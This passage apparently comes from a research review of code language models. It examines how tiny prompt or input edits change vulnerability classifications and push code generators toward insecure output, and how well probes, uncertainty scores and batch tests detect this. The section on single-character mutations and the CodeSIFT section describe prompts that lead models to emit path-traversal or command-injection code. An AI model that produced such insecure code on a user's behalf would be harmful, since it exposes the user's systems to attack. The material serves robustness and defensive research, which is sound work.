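Classifiers can learn to respond to repairs. Lu and colleagues trained PatchCon, a version of CodeBERT, to separate the embeddings of each vulnerable function and its repaired version. This training raised the share of fully correct kernel pairs from 4.9% to 32.6%, and the average difference between the two functions' scores from 0.0035 to 0.184. Without the vulnerable–repaired pairs in training, the share of fully correct pairs fell to 7.2%.

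Much of the improvement disappears on new vulnerabilities. PatchCon classified both members correctly in 24.0% of test pairs whose vulnerability didn't appear in the training or validation data, and in 16.2% of 111 pairs from May 2025, more than a year after the newest training example. On the 2025 pairs, the average score difference was only 0.032.

PatchCon did better on the smallest repairs than on the largest. It got both versions right in 33.3% of the pairs that differ by one or two lines, but in only 21.4% of those that differ by more than ten. In one function, the repair added `|| set->dead` to a condition, and the score dropped from 0.743 to 0.264. In another, the repair added a missing check after a memory allocation, and the score barely changed, from 0.9981 to 0.9988. Lu and colleagues suggest that such allocations are common in kernel code with or without the check, so adding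 one may hardly change the embedding.

Wrong labels account for some of the failures on these benchmarks, but probably not most. If the original function was never vulnerable, "safe" is the right answer for both versions. Ding and colleagues had experts check samples of functions labelled vulnerable. In PrimeVul, 86% to 92% of the labels were correct, depending on how they had been assigned, compared with 36% in VulnPatchPairs, an older set of pairs.

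Other pairs may be impossible for a person or a model to judge from the function alone. The bounds check in a repaired function is redundant if every caller already limits the input length, but the function's code doesn't include its callers.

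## Prompt changes in code generation and what hidden states reveal

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so it is easy to see whether an edit to the input changed its answer. Generated code is harder to check because a prompt has no single correct output, and comparing two programs line by line doesn't show whether the edit did any harm. Researchers have to run both programs against tests, and even a program that passes can be insecure.

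Generation can also turn a tiny change in the model's probabilities into a very different program. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose it is about to start a loop and gives `for` a probability of 0.41 and `while` a probability of 0.40. A model that always picks the most likely token writes `for`. If an edit to the prompt moves 0.01 from `for` to `while`, the model writes `while`, and the rest of the program has to fit that choice. The largest probability at that token is 0.41 in both cases, so a confidence score based on it wouldn't change.

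Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, give an example with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The task was to order jobs that arrive at different times, always taking the shortest waiting job next. Given the normal description, the model sorted all jobs by length. When the description contained irregular capital letters, the model simulated a clock and chose among the jobs that had already arrived. The edit changed the whole approach, but neither program works as printed in the paper. The sorting program ignores arrival times, and the simulation never removes a finished job from the list, so it runs forever.

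### Single-character changes and security

Most earlier studies of small prompt changes checked only whether the generated code worked. Sternfeld and colleagues cite one in which such changes lowered performance on a set of short Python tasks by up to 21.2%. Their own 2026 study also checks security, using 108 tasks in five programming languages from the CWEval benchmark. Each task has tests for a particular security weakness, such as letting an attacker insert commands.

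Sternfeld and colleagues tested CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, so chance should not affect the output. They tried 18 mutations at each token position in a prompt. Six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six changed the whole token.

For the unedited prompts, the table gives the share of programs that worked, followed by the share that were both working and secure:

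| Language | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0% / 10.0% | 50.0% / 21.7% | 61.7% / 33.3% |
| C++ | 41.3% / 19.0% | 54.0% / 22.2% | 71.4% / 52.4% |
| Go | 40.4% / 14.0% | 36.8% / 15.8% | 63.2% / 38.6% |
| JavaScript | 49.3% / 26.1% | 65.2% / 39.1% | 60.9% / 43.5% |
| Python | 76.0% / 40.0% | 82.7% / 38.7% | 88.0% / 56.0% |

More than half of DeepSeek-Coder's working Python programs were insecure.

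Prompt mutations changed the outcome for a large share of the tasks and did more harm than good, especially with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust model. The size of the mutation made little difference. In Python, many tasks were affected, but each by only a small fraction of its mutations, while in Go, few tasks were affected, but each by a large fraction. Mutations broke working code more often than they made it insecure while leaving it working.

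The study averages improvements over tasks that originally failed and deteriorations over tasks that originally passed, so "more harm than good" does not necessarily mean that the total number of passing tasks falls much. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks pass, 5% of mutations break a passing task, and 3% fix a failing one. An average mutation then breaks 2.0 tasks and fixes 1.8, so the total hardly changes even though a passing task is more likely to change outcome than a failing one. The failing group is usually larger, since most of the joint pass rates in the table are below 50%.

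Sternfeld and colleagues checked that the changes weren't just noise by generating three programs from each unedited prompt. The test results differed among the three in only 2 of 324 cases, which they attribute to rounding on the graphics processors. The pass rates suggest that the number was somewhat higher. A pass rate of 38.7% on the 25 Python tasks can't come from one program per task, but it matches 29 passes out of 75 programs. Since 29 isn't divisible by three, at least one task must have had mixed results. If all the rates are averages over three programs, the same reasoning applies to eight of the 15 combinations of model and language, so at least eight cases varied.

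Eight out of 324 is still small, but the study counts a task as affected if at least ten of 1,800 mutations, or one in 180, change its outcome. A task on which the model is close to a tie might reach that threshold through rounding alone. With a stricter threshold of 50 mutations, many tasks still counted as affected in whether the code worked, but fewer counted as affected only in security.

At temperature 0.8 the model picks tokens partly at random, so the researchers generated ten programs from each original and each mutated prompt and tested whether the pass counts differed by more than chance. The overall results were similar, but this test can detect only large effects. For example, a drop from ten passing programs with the original prompt to six with the mutated one isn't significant (p = 0.087), even before correcting for the number of tests.

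### Where the change falls

Mutations did the most damage around the centre of the prompt, which in CWEval usually contains the task description. The damage rose through the first third of the prompt and fell off towards the end.

At most positions, only a few of the 18 mutations had any effect, so the effect depended on the replacement as well as the position. One such case is the change from "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", which made DeepSeek-Coder omit a path check from a function that unpacks an archive. The change falls on token 26 of 102, in a sentence about what the function should return if unpacking fails. The function generated from the original prompt works out where each file would end up and compares that path with the destination folder. The one generated from the mutated prompt checks only whether the archive and the folder exist, so it would accept a file named `../../etc/passwd`.

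The label "secure" means that a program passed the benchmark's security test, but the version with that label still has a vulnerability. It compares the two paths character by character, so a file meant for `/data/output` could still end up in `/data/output-old`, which begins with the same characters.

In another case, changing three characters turned "path" into "LotY" in a C++ task about listing a directory. Qwen3-Coder's original code passed the directory name to the listing program as a separate argument. After the change, its code pasted the name into a shell command, so a directory name such as `tmp && echo hacked!` runs a second command. Sternfeld and colleagues say the edit removed the cue that the path is untrusted. That explanation is doubtful, because the sentence still contains "user-provided" and the prompt still describes the parameter as a user-provided directory path.

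At a few positions, nearly all 18 mutations changed the outcome. The tokens there tended to carry essential information, such as the values in a worked example. One C task is to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied subdomain. Changing the example values made Qwen3-Coder leave out its check of each character in the subdomain.

The same kind of edit can also make code safer. A Python task asks for an address that ends in a user ID, and Qwen3-Coder's original answer inserted the ID without checking it. At least 70% of mutations to "user ID" in the description, or to the example ID `aBc123`, led the model to add a check that the ID contains only letters and digits. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the model falls back on its pretraining when an essential part of the prompt is damaged.

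### Predicting the outcome before any code exists

A model's hidden state at the end of the prompt might already indicate whether the program it generates will be insecure. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness. Each probe uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer to predict whether the program will both work and be secure. For each probe, they generated code from mutated versions of the same prompt, ran the code to label the examples, and used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.

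The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model. The choice of layer mattered little beyond the first third of the network. Results varied much more between weaknesses:

| Weakness | Group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Input handling | 0.857 |
| Command injection | Input handling | 0.830 |
| SQL injection | Input handling | 0.780 |
| Path traversal in archives | Input handling | 0.749 |
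| XPath injection | Input handling | 0.640 |
| Weak AES encryption | Insecure defaults | 0.761 |
| File permissions | Insecure defaults | 0.728 |
| Signature verification | Insecure defaults | 0.588 |
| Weak DSA keys | Insecure defaults | 0.584 |

The mean over all nine input-handling weaknesses was 0.753, against 0.674 for the nine insecure defaults. Sternfeld and colleagues think this difference reflects when the model makes each decision. Safe input handling usually requires an extra check, which affects the structure of the whole function. A safe default may depend on one number or keyword, which the model chooses only when it reaches that point in the code. The exceptions fit this account, since using AES safely takes several statements and preventing XPath injection takes only a local change to a query.

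The researchers grouped the weaknesses by hand, apparently after noticing which ones had high scores, so the significance test (p = 0.009) is less convincing than it looks. A similar gap appears when the probes predict only whether the code works (0.731 against 0.675), which a theory about security checks doesn't directly explain.

The probes may also be detecting which token was mutated rather than a security decision. Each token position has 18 mutations, and a random split puts about 14 of them in the training set. At positions where almost any mutation changes the outcome, a probe can predict the outcome just by recognising which token was mutated. It would then do well on the remaining mutations of that token but might be useless on another prompt. Holding out whole positions or whole tasks would test this.

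These probes predict faulty code rather than detect edits, so a mutated prompt that still leads to good code counts as a negative example. Training the probes requires generating and testing thousands of programs for each task, which no operator could do for every new request. Combinations in which fewer than 10% of mutations changed the outcome had too few examples to train on, so the researchers excluded them, and the results therefore describe the more fragile tasks.

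A probe with an AUROC of 0.753 would be of limited use for flagging prompts that lead to faulty code. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts lead to faulty code, and the probe's scores for the two groups of prompts follow normal distributions with equal variance. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the probe would catch about 38 of the 100 and raise 90 false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.674, it would catch about 26 at the same false-positive rate.

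### Hard problems and bad programs

A similar probe did much better in Di Cicco (2026), *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which used 444 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Qwen3-4B solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. A linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden state predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.881.

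Prompt length could explain part of this, since it alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a line predicting each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the fitted values, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length and leaves all other differences between easy and hard problems, such as topic.

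This matters because Di Cicco's probe compares different problems, while each probe in the mutation study compares versions of one problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A score that depends only on the problem could give every program for the easy problem the same high value and every program for the hard one the same low value. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all 20 programs but 0.5 among programs for the same problem.

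In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs per problem and then give a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. These verdicts were poor, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on correct programs and the accuracy on incorrect ones) of 57% to 74%. The researchers therefore tried to predict both whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right.

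For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only the prompt predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.891, and one that also read the finished program scored 0.886. The program therefore added nothing measurable, and the probe mostly detected which problems the model can solve. Among programs for the same problem, the prompt-only probe scored 0.514. It couldn't do much better than 0.5 because all ten programs share a prompt and therefore practically the same hidden state. For gpt-oss, the prompt-only probe was weaker, with an overall AUROC of 0.720.

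Campos and colleagues then trained their predictors on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. They used the same set of problems in Python, C++ and Java, but kept training and test problems separate. Confidence in the table is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" for the program, or to its own answer for the verdict.

| Model and score | Program, same language | Program, new language | Verdict, same language | Verdict, new language |
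|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, causal probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, causal probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Confidence performed almost as it had before the language changed, but the probes' advantage over it shrank considerably. For program correctness on gpt-oss, the advantage disappeared, so an operator without labelled programs in the new language would do about as well using the model's own probability of "Yes" as using a probe.

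The causal probe uses only six directions in the hidden state. The researchers find them by copying part of the hidden state from one program's run into another's and searching for the part that changes the verdict accordingly. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, these directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, while random sets of six scored 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss, the layers where copying controlled the verdict almost perfectly were no better than random at predicting whether the verdict was right, so a part of the network that can change an answer doesn't necessarily show whether that answer is wrong.

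Changing the benchmark hurt verdict prediction more. The ordinary probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, trained on LiveCodeBench, fell from 0.699 to 0.480 when tested on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. The probe for program correctness fell from 0.844 to 0.656, but most of that drop comes from the harder benchmark, since even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 there.

Agreement between sampled programs, which resembles an ensemble score, was no more reliable. Campos and colleagues measured the spread of hidden states across several programs for the same problem and used it to predict whether the model would solve that problem. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it was 0.660 on LiveCodeBench and 0.518 on BigCodeBench.

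Neither Di Cicco nor Campos and colleagues edited any prompts. A probe trained to tell hard problems from easy ones would probably give nearly the same score to a prompt containing "otherwise," and one containing "otherwiseV", because both prompts describe the same problem. High AUROCs across problems are therefore weak evidence that the effect of a small edit can be predicted from a hidden state.

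### Uncertainty while the model writes

The model produces token probabilities at every step, so in principle they can show choices it makes after reading the prompt, which hidden states at the end of the prompt can't. Liu and colleagues recorded these probabilities while models wrote code from perturbed task descriptions. The perturbations changed capitalisation, letters or word endings, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the description into another language and back. In half of the runs, the model first had to write its plan as pseudocode, a form of chain-of-thought prompting.

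Writing a plan didn't reliably help, even with clean descriptions. On a set of hard Python problems, it lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 17.1% to 8.1% for CodeLlama-13B and from 55.2% to 49.0% for GPT-5 mini, but raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 26.2% to 27.6%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did worse on the hard problems but improved on BigCodeBench, from 7.4% to 10.4%.

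The plan did change which edits mattered. Changing word endings, such as "returns" to "returned", changed the pass rate by an average of 22% with a plan and 10% without one. Translating the prompt into another language and back changed it by 6% with a plan and 10% without. These averages ignore the sign, so improvements count as much as losses. Some of the pass rates are also so low that a few tasks can shift them noticeably. DeepSeek-Coder's 7.4% on BigCodeBench is 22 of 298 tasks, so gaining or losing two tasks changes that rate by 9%. Since the models sampled tokens at random, some of the measured sensitivity is probably noise.

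Qwen2.5-Coder also improved when the prompt warned that the description might contain such errors. On clean descriptions without a plan, the warning raised its first-attempt success on the hard problems from 26.2% to 32.4%. Liu and colleagues think the extra instructions made the task more explicit.

Uncertainty early in the output was a poor predictor of whether the program would fail. Liu and colleagues averaged the entropy, and the gap between the two most likely tokens, over the first 30% to 40% of the output. They summarise the AUROC for predicting failure as about 0.55 to 0.60, but their detailed results for entropy are 0.43 for DeepSeek-Coder, 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.43 for gpt-oss-20b. They treat values below 0.5 as predicting in the wrong direction and subtract them from 1, which gives 0.57, 0.52 and 0.57. If anything, failing programs began with slightly lower entropy than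 successful ones. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Combining several early measurements raised the AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.69. Whether the model wrote a plan first made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the first jump in uncertainty lies from landmarks in the output, such as the start of the code or the first loop or condition. None of the seven kinds of edit shifted this distance significantly between clean and perturbed descriptions. They take this stability as a sign that the landmarks are meaningful, but it also makes the distance a weak signal for detection. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.114, for random capitals, so a detector that flags outputs on one side of a distance threshold could have a true-positive rate at most 11.4 points above its false-positive rate. By the same argument as for total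 variation distance, its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.61.

### Testing a batch of prompts

A single prompt may give too weak a signal, but averaging over many can reveal a small shift. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) uses this averaging to look for prompts written to make a model produce insecure code. Its test, CodeSIFT, estimates how much the model's parameters would have to change to accommodate the code it has just written. Code unlike the training data should require a larger change.

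1. Take 100 programs from a public collection of source code and measure how the model's gradients usually vary. (A gradient says how the loss changes with each parameter.)
2. For each prompt in the batch, generate 25 programs.
3. Compute the gradient for each program, and shrink it in the directions in which gradients are usually large.
4. Use the average size of the result as the prompt's score.
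5. Compare the batch's scores with those of a clean reference batch in a one-sided t-test, and flag the batch if its mean is significantly higher.

The third step resembles whitening embeddings, but is applied to gradients. To keep the computation manageable, CodeSIFT uses only some of the weights in each layer and roughly approximates how their gradients vary together.

Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 malicious and 400 harmless prompts. Half of the malicious prompts concern logins and permissions, and the rest concern servers and cloud infrastructure. The researchers combined malicious and harmless prompts in batches, varied the proportion of malicious ones, and tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

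| Malicious prompts | AUROC at the lowest rate tested | AUROC at high rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and permissions | 0.6 to 0.85 | Almost 1 |
| Servers and cloud | Not stated | 0.88 to 0.98 |

For logins and permissions, the AUROC approached 1 once 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. In one set of experiments, batches of 20 to 30 prompts were enough for near-perfect detection, and five programs per prompt worked about as well as 25. Detection was hardest in small batches with few malicious prompts. When no prompts in the batch were malicious, the false-positive rate stayed close to the chosen significance level, between 1% and 9%.

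Quinzan and colleagues compared CodeSIFT with three tools that scan generated code for known insecure patterns. One, Bandit, did almost as well as CodeSIFT on DeepSeek-Coder's login code but stayed near chance with the other two models. The other two tools often flagged harmless batches more than malicious ones.

These AUROCs are for distinguishing batches, so they aren't comparable with the probes' AUROCs. The score might also respond to things other than insecurity, such as program length. CodeSIFT sums the loss over all tokens in a program, so longer programs will tend to have larger gradients, and Quinzan and colleagues don't report whether the malicious prompts led to longer programs. A batch of harmless prompts on an unfamiliar subject might also raise an alarm. The experiments didn't test this, because their harmless batches came from the same pool as the reference.

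CodeSIFT hasn't been tested on typos, and it may not work on them because it assumes that insecure code is unusual for the model. When "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder drop the path check, the model wrote a short, ordinary function of a kind that presumably appears in many public repositories. Accommodating that function would require hardly any change to the model's parameters.

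## Comparisons across base models

If edited inputs are easier to detect with one model than with another, the reason may be the model, the edit, the score or the task. Separating these would require testing confidence, distance and ensemble scores on both language and code models under the same small edits. No such study seems to exist, so the comparison has to rely on experiments that weren't designed to be compared.

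Two studies cover both text and code, but neither tries to detect edited inputs. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) tested 12 uncertainty methods for predicting faulty outputs from large language models. Code generation was its only code task, and it warns that other models may behave differently. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on code alone, using the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, and found that the probe could also detect made-up claims in ordinary text, although its probabilities were less reliable there than on code.

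The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang (2025), in *CodeImprove*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which was pretrained on text, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which were pretrained on code, to find vulnerable C functions. All three classifiers were right on about 62% of the 2,732 test functions. The table shows how well three scores separated their right answers from their wrong ones:

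| Score | RoBERTa | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.574 | 0.552 | 0.455 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Ensemble of separately trained models | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.507 |

Pretraining the base model on code made almost no difference to the results for dropout or the ensemble. Dropout also did well on a second task, predicting defects in contest programs, and had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and task.

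The exact values are somewhat suspect. With only two labels, the largest probability, the entropy and several other scores in the study rank the functions in the same order, so their AUROCs should be equal, or add up to 1 if one score runs in the opposite direction. For CodeBERT, the six equivalent scores have AUROCs from 0.414 to 0.589. Even after reversing the scores with AUROCs below 0.5, the range is 0.527 to 0.589, so something other than the ranking must have affected the results. Dropout's lead over the largest probability on CodeBERT is only slightly larger than this unexplained spread.

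Rathnasuriya and colleagues also propose their own score, which, like Dissector, checks whether sub-models built on the classifier's intermediate layers agree with the full model. They report an AUROC of 0.924, which is surprisingly high. If that figure applied to vulnerability detection and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, reversing the flagged answers would raise CodeBERT's accuracy from 63% to about 85%. Their system instead rewrites the flagged functions and reaches 71.5%. As described, the score also treats correct and incorrect predictions differently, which would require the true label, though "correct" may only mean that a sub-model agrees with the full model.

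### DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, moved from small encoders to two generative models with 7 billion parameters. They tested 13 scores on classification and 16 on generation, and published four of each. These are the AUROCs for predicting errors in vulnerability detection:

| Score | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | CodeLlama-7B |
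|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Entropy | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.580 | 0.559 |

The inputs were ordinary benchmark functions, so the figures don't measure whether any score can detect an edit. They are low even for predicting errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.621 means that a threshold that flags 10% of right answers catches only about 20% of wrong ones.

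Dropout and the largest probability give the same results to three decimals on both models. They would match if dropout was inactive, because every pass over an input would then give the same answer. Dropout has no effect if a network has no dropout layers, if their rate is zero, or if the software turns them off during prediction. The paper doesn't describe how the passes were run, so this explanation is a guess. But active dropout would be unlikely to match both values this closely, and it clearly changed the results for the smaller models in 2025. The table is therefore weak evidence that dropout doesn't work on large code models.

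The paper also doesn't report how many models the ensemble contained or how they differed. Even with a good ensemble, variance can be a poor predictor of errors. Suppose five classifiers all give one function a 0.55 probability of being vulnerable, and give another function probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8. The first function has zero variance, although its prediction is little better than a guess. Ranking by variance would therefore make the second function look riskier, while the average probability correctly identifies the first as riskier. If most errors occur on functions to which all members give probabilities near 0.5, variance will predict errors less well than the confidence of a single model.

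For code generation, the task was to predict which programs would fail their tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short programming problems. Semantic entropy compares several generated programs, and label probability needs only the model's outputs.

| Score | DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | CodeLlama, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.621 | 0.666 | 0.561 | 0.574 |
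| Entropy | 0.615 | 0.628 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.534 |
| Label probability | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.466 | 0.535 |

Perplexity's AUROC depended more on the benchmark than on the model. CodeLlama's lead of 0.045 on HumanEval+ could easily be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 164 tasks. With one program per task, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.04. Models with similar AUROCs can still respond differently to edited prompts, and Qwen3-Coder was steadier than DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama in the mutation experiments of Sternfeld and colleagues.

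Generating more programs doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Code-MUE* (2026), which runs the generated programs to measure how much they disagree, describes a task that asks for the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's programs agreed almost completely, with an entropy of 0.0485, but all of them failed, presumably because the model read "even digits" as "even numbers". *Code-MUE* found a cluster of such tasks, with almost no uncertainty and no correct programs.

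Small edits can also correct a wrong prediction. Rathnasuriya and Yang took functions that a classifier was likely to get wrong, rewrote them with label-preserving edits such as renaming variables or restructuring loops, and kept the version with the best reliability score. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 71.5% for CodeBERT, but only from 63.0% to 65.3% for GraphCodeBERT. Searching for a better version took 50 to 59 seconds per function.

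A score can also transfer well on one base model and badly on another. Campos and colleagues tested a method that compares passing and failing programs for the same problem, finds the main direction in which their hidden states differ, and scores new programs along it. When the programming language changed, its AUROC for predicting whether a program was correct fell by 0.009 on Qwen3-Coder-30B and by 0.094 on gpt-oss-20b. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each model was tested on its own programs, and about 42% of Qwen's Python programs passed their tests, against 77% of gpt-oss's.

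### Deciding when to defer

A weak error score could still be useful if the model can decline to answer. In a companion paper, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, propose the following procedure:

1. Compute an uncertainty score for the model's answer.
2. Convert it into an estimated probability that the answer is correct, a step called calibration.
3. Accept the answer if this probability is above a threshold.
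4. Otherwise, pass the input to another tool. For classification this could be a program analyser. For generation, the system could add documentation to the prompt, ask for a plan, or split the task into smaller ones.

Only the calibration has been tested so far. On MBPP+, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the model's confidence into a probability, giving wrong answers extra weight. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score fell from 0.273 to 0.162 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 0.220 to 0.172 for CodeLlama. DeepSeek-Coder's original confidence scored worse than always stating 50%, which would give 0.25.

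The rising curve improves the probabilities but not the choice of which answers to defer. Like temperature scaling with two classes, it keeps the answers in the same order, so a system that defers the least certain 20% defers the same answers as before. The paper reports over 70% accuracy on the 80% of answers the system accepts, but not the accuracy on all answers, so the benefit of deferring is unknown and may be small. For example, if 65% of all answers were correct and the score had an AUROC of 0.561, the same as DeepSeek-Coder's perplexity on this benchmark, deferring a fifth of the answers would raise accuracy to only about 67%.

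The improvement in the Brier score is hard to explain. Isotonic regression, another method in the comparison, fits the rising curve with the lowest Brier score on the fitting data, and its Brier score for DeepSeek-Coder was 0.216. Another rising curve shouldn't do much better on the same scores unless isotonic regression overfitted badly.

The method for defect prediction is more promising because it trains a small model on all the logits, which can change the order of the answers. It lowered the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.098 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 0.137 to 0.089 for Qwen-Coder. With a fifth of the answers deferred, accuracy was above 90%, but the accuracy over all answers is again not reported. Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared 16 uncertainty scores across defect prediction, vulnerability detection and code generation, and found none that worked well on all three.

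### Pretrained and fine-tuned representations

For distance scores, fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of base model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that whether fine-tuning is needed depends on the type of shift. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, they compared the same RoBERTa model before and after fine-tuning, on four pairs of datasets with a background shift, such as short and long film reviews, and four with a semantic shift, where the OOD texts belonged to new classes. A more optimistic view is that fine-tuning isn't needed, and the title of a paper cited in *Trust The Typical* (2026) calls pretrained language models "near perfect for out-of-domain detection".

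| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained | 0.927 | 0.787 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning made new classes easier and new backgrounds harder to detect. The Mahalanobis detector missed 30% of the texts with a new background before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards, at a threshold that kept 95% of normal texts.

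Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to features that a sentiment classifier doesn't need. One is sentence length, which alone nearly separates the long reviews (230 tokens on average) from the short ones (19). Another is whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, which is itself a small perturbation. During fine-tuning on the short reviews, the researchers repeatedly trained probes to recover these two features from the embeddings. Both probes got worse as fine-tuning went on, as did the detection of long reviews.

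Information about a small edit can therefore fade during fine-tuning even as the classifier improves. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of swapped words, so its success before fine-tuning doesn't mean that a distance score would have detected the swaps.

Gentler fine-tuning preserved some of the information that was otherwise lost. The best method trained only the new output layer first, then the whole network. It reduced the share of missed background shifts from 81% to 60%, but raised the share of missed semantic shifts from 34% to 42%.

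GNOME, the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, combines both versions of the model. It computes the Mahalanobis distance D in each, standardises it with the mean m and standard deviation s of the distances for normal validation texts, and averages the results:

score = ½ × [(D_pretrained − m_pretrained) ÷ s_pretrained + (D_fine-tuned − m_fine-tuned) ÷ s_fine-tuned]

Averaging the two distances lowered the share of missed OOD texts by a mean of 8.1 percentage points across all eight pairs, compared with the best earlier method. However, it weakens the signal when only one distance responds. Suppose the two distances vary independently on normal texts, and a shift raises one by two standard deviations and leaves the other unchanged. The distance that rose would have an AUROC of 0.92 on its own, but the average would have an AUROC of 0.84.

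Nobody seems to have tested whether small edits are easier to detect with a model before or after fine-tuning. By analogy, typos should be easier to detect before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning might help with edits that change the label. However, Ievtushenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning made almost no difference to detecting unfamiliar C functions.

Feng and colleagues (2026), working on chatbot monitoring, found that a Mahalanobis detector worked better with the hidden states of a fine-tuned safety classifier than with those of the original model. Many detectors can't be applied directly to a model that writes text because they assume that the base model is a classifier, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. *AP-OOD* uses information from individual tokens, and improved detection for summarisation and translation models. In principle, this could reduce the dilution that occurs when a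 detector averages over all tokens. However, its examples of OOD inputs are large shifts, such as a recipe sent to a model that summarises news.

### Why success on new topics doesn't carry over

A change of topic gives a detector several signals at once, but a small edit may leave only one, and a distance score has no information about which direction that signal lies in.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measures how much performance detectors lose by using only normal data. It compares these ordinary detectors with a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD examples. On a very large shift, from photographs of objects to photographs of house numbers, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.001 higher than that of the best ordinary detector. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10 on most of the smaller shifts and about 0.29 on the hardest. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.87 on every shift,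 so the embeddings still contained most of the information needed to separate normal from OOD examples, but the ordinary detectors did not fully use it.

The same paper tested a detector that perturbs an input and measures how the input's embedding changes. The detector did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance in 10 of 12 settings. The measurements of that change were the least useful part of the detector.

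The size of the change is also a problem. *CreativeBench* (2026) used an embedding model for code to measure cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) after edits that don't affect what a program does:

| Comparison | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| One variable renamed | 0.0008 |
| Formatting changed | 0.0045 |
| Short comment added | 0.0075 |
| Comments lengthened from 184 to 801 characters | 0.0333 |
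| Different models' solutions to the same task (average) | 0.0813 |

In cosine distance, two ordinary solutions to the same task are about 100 times as far apart as a function and its renamed version. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle between the vectors. The straight-line distances between unit vectors are 0.04 for the renaming and 0.40 for the two solutions. By the triangle inequality, renaming can change the function's distance to any other program by at most 0.04. If that distance is usually around 0.40, renaming can change a nearest-neighbour score by at most a tenth, and the scores of ordinary functions surely differ by more than that.

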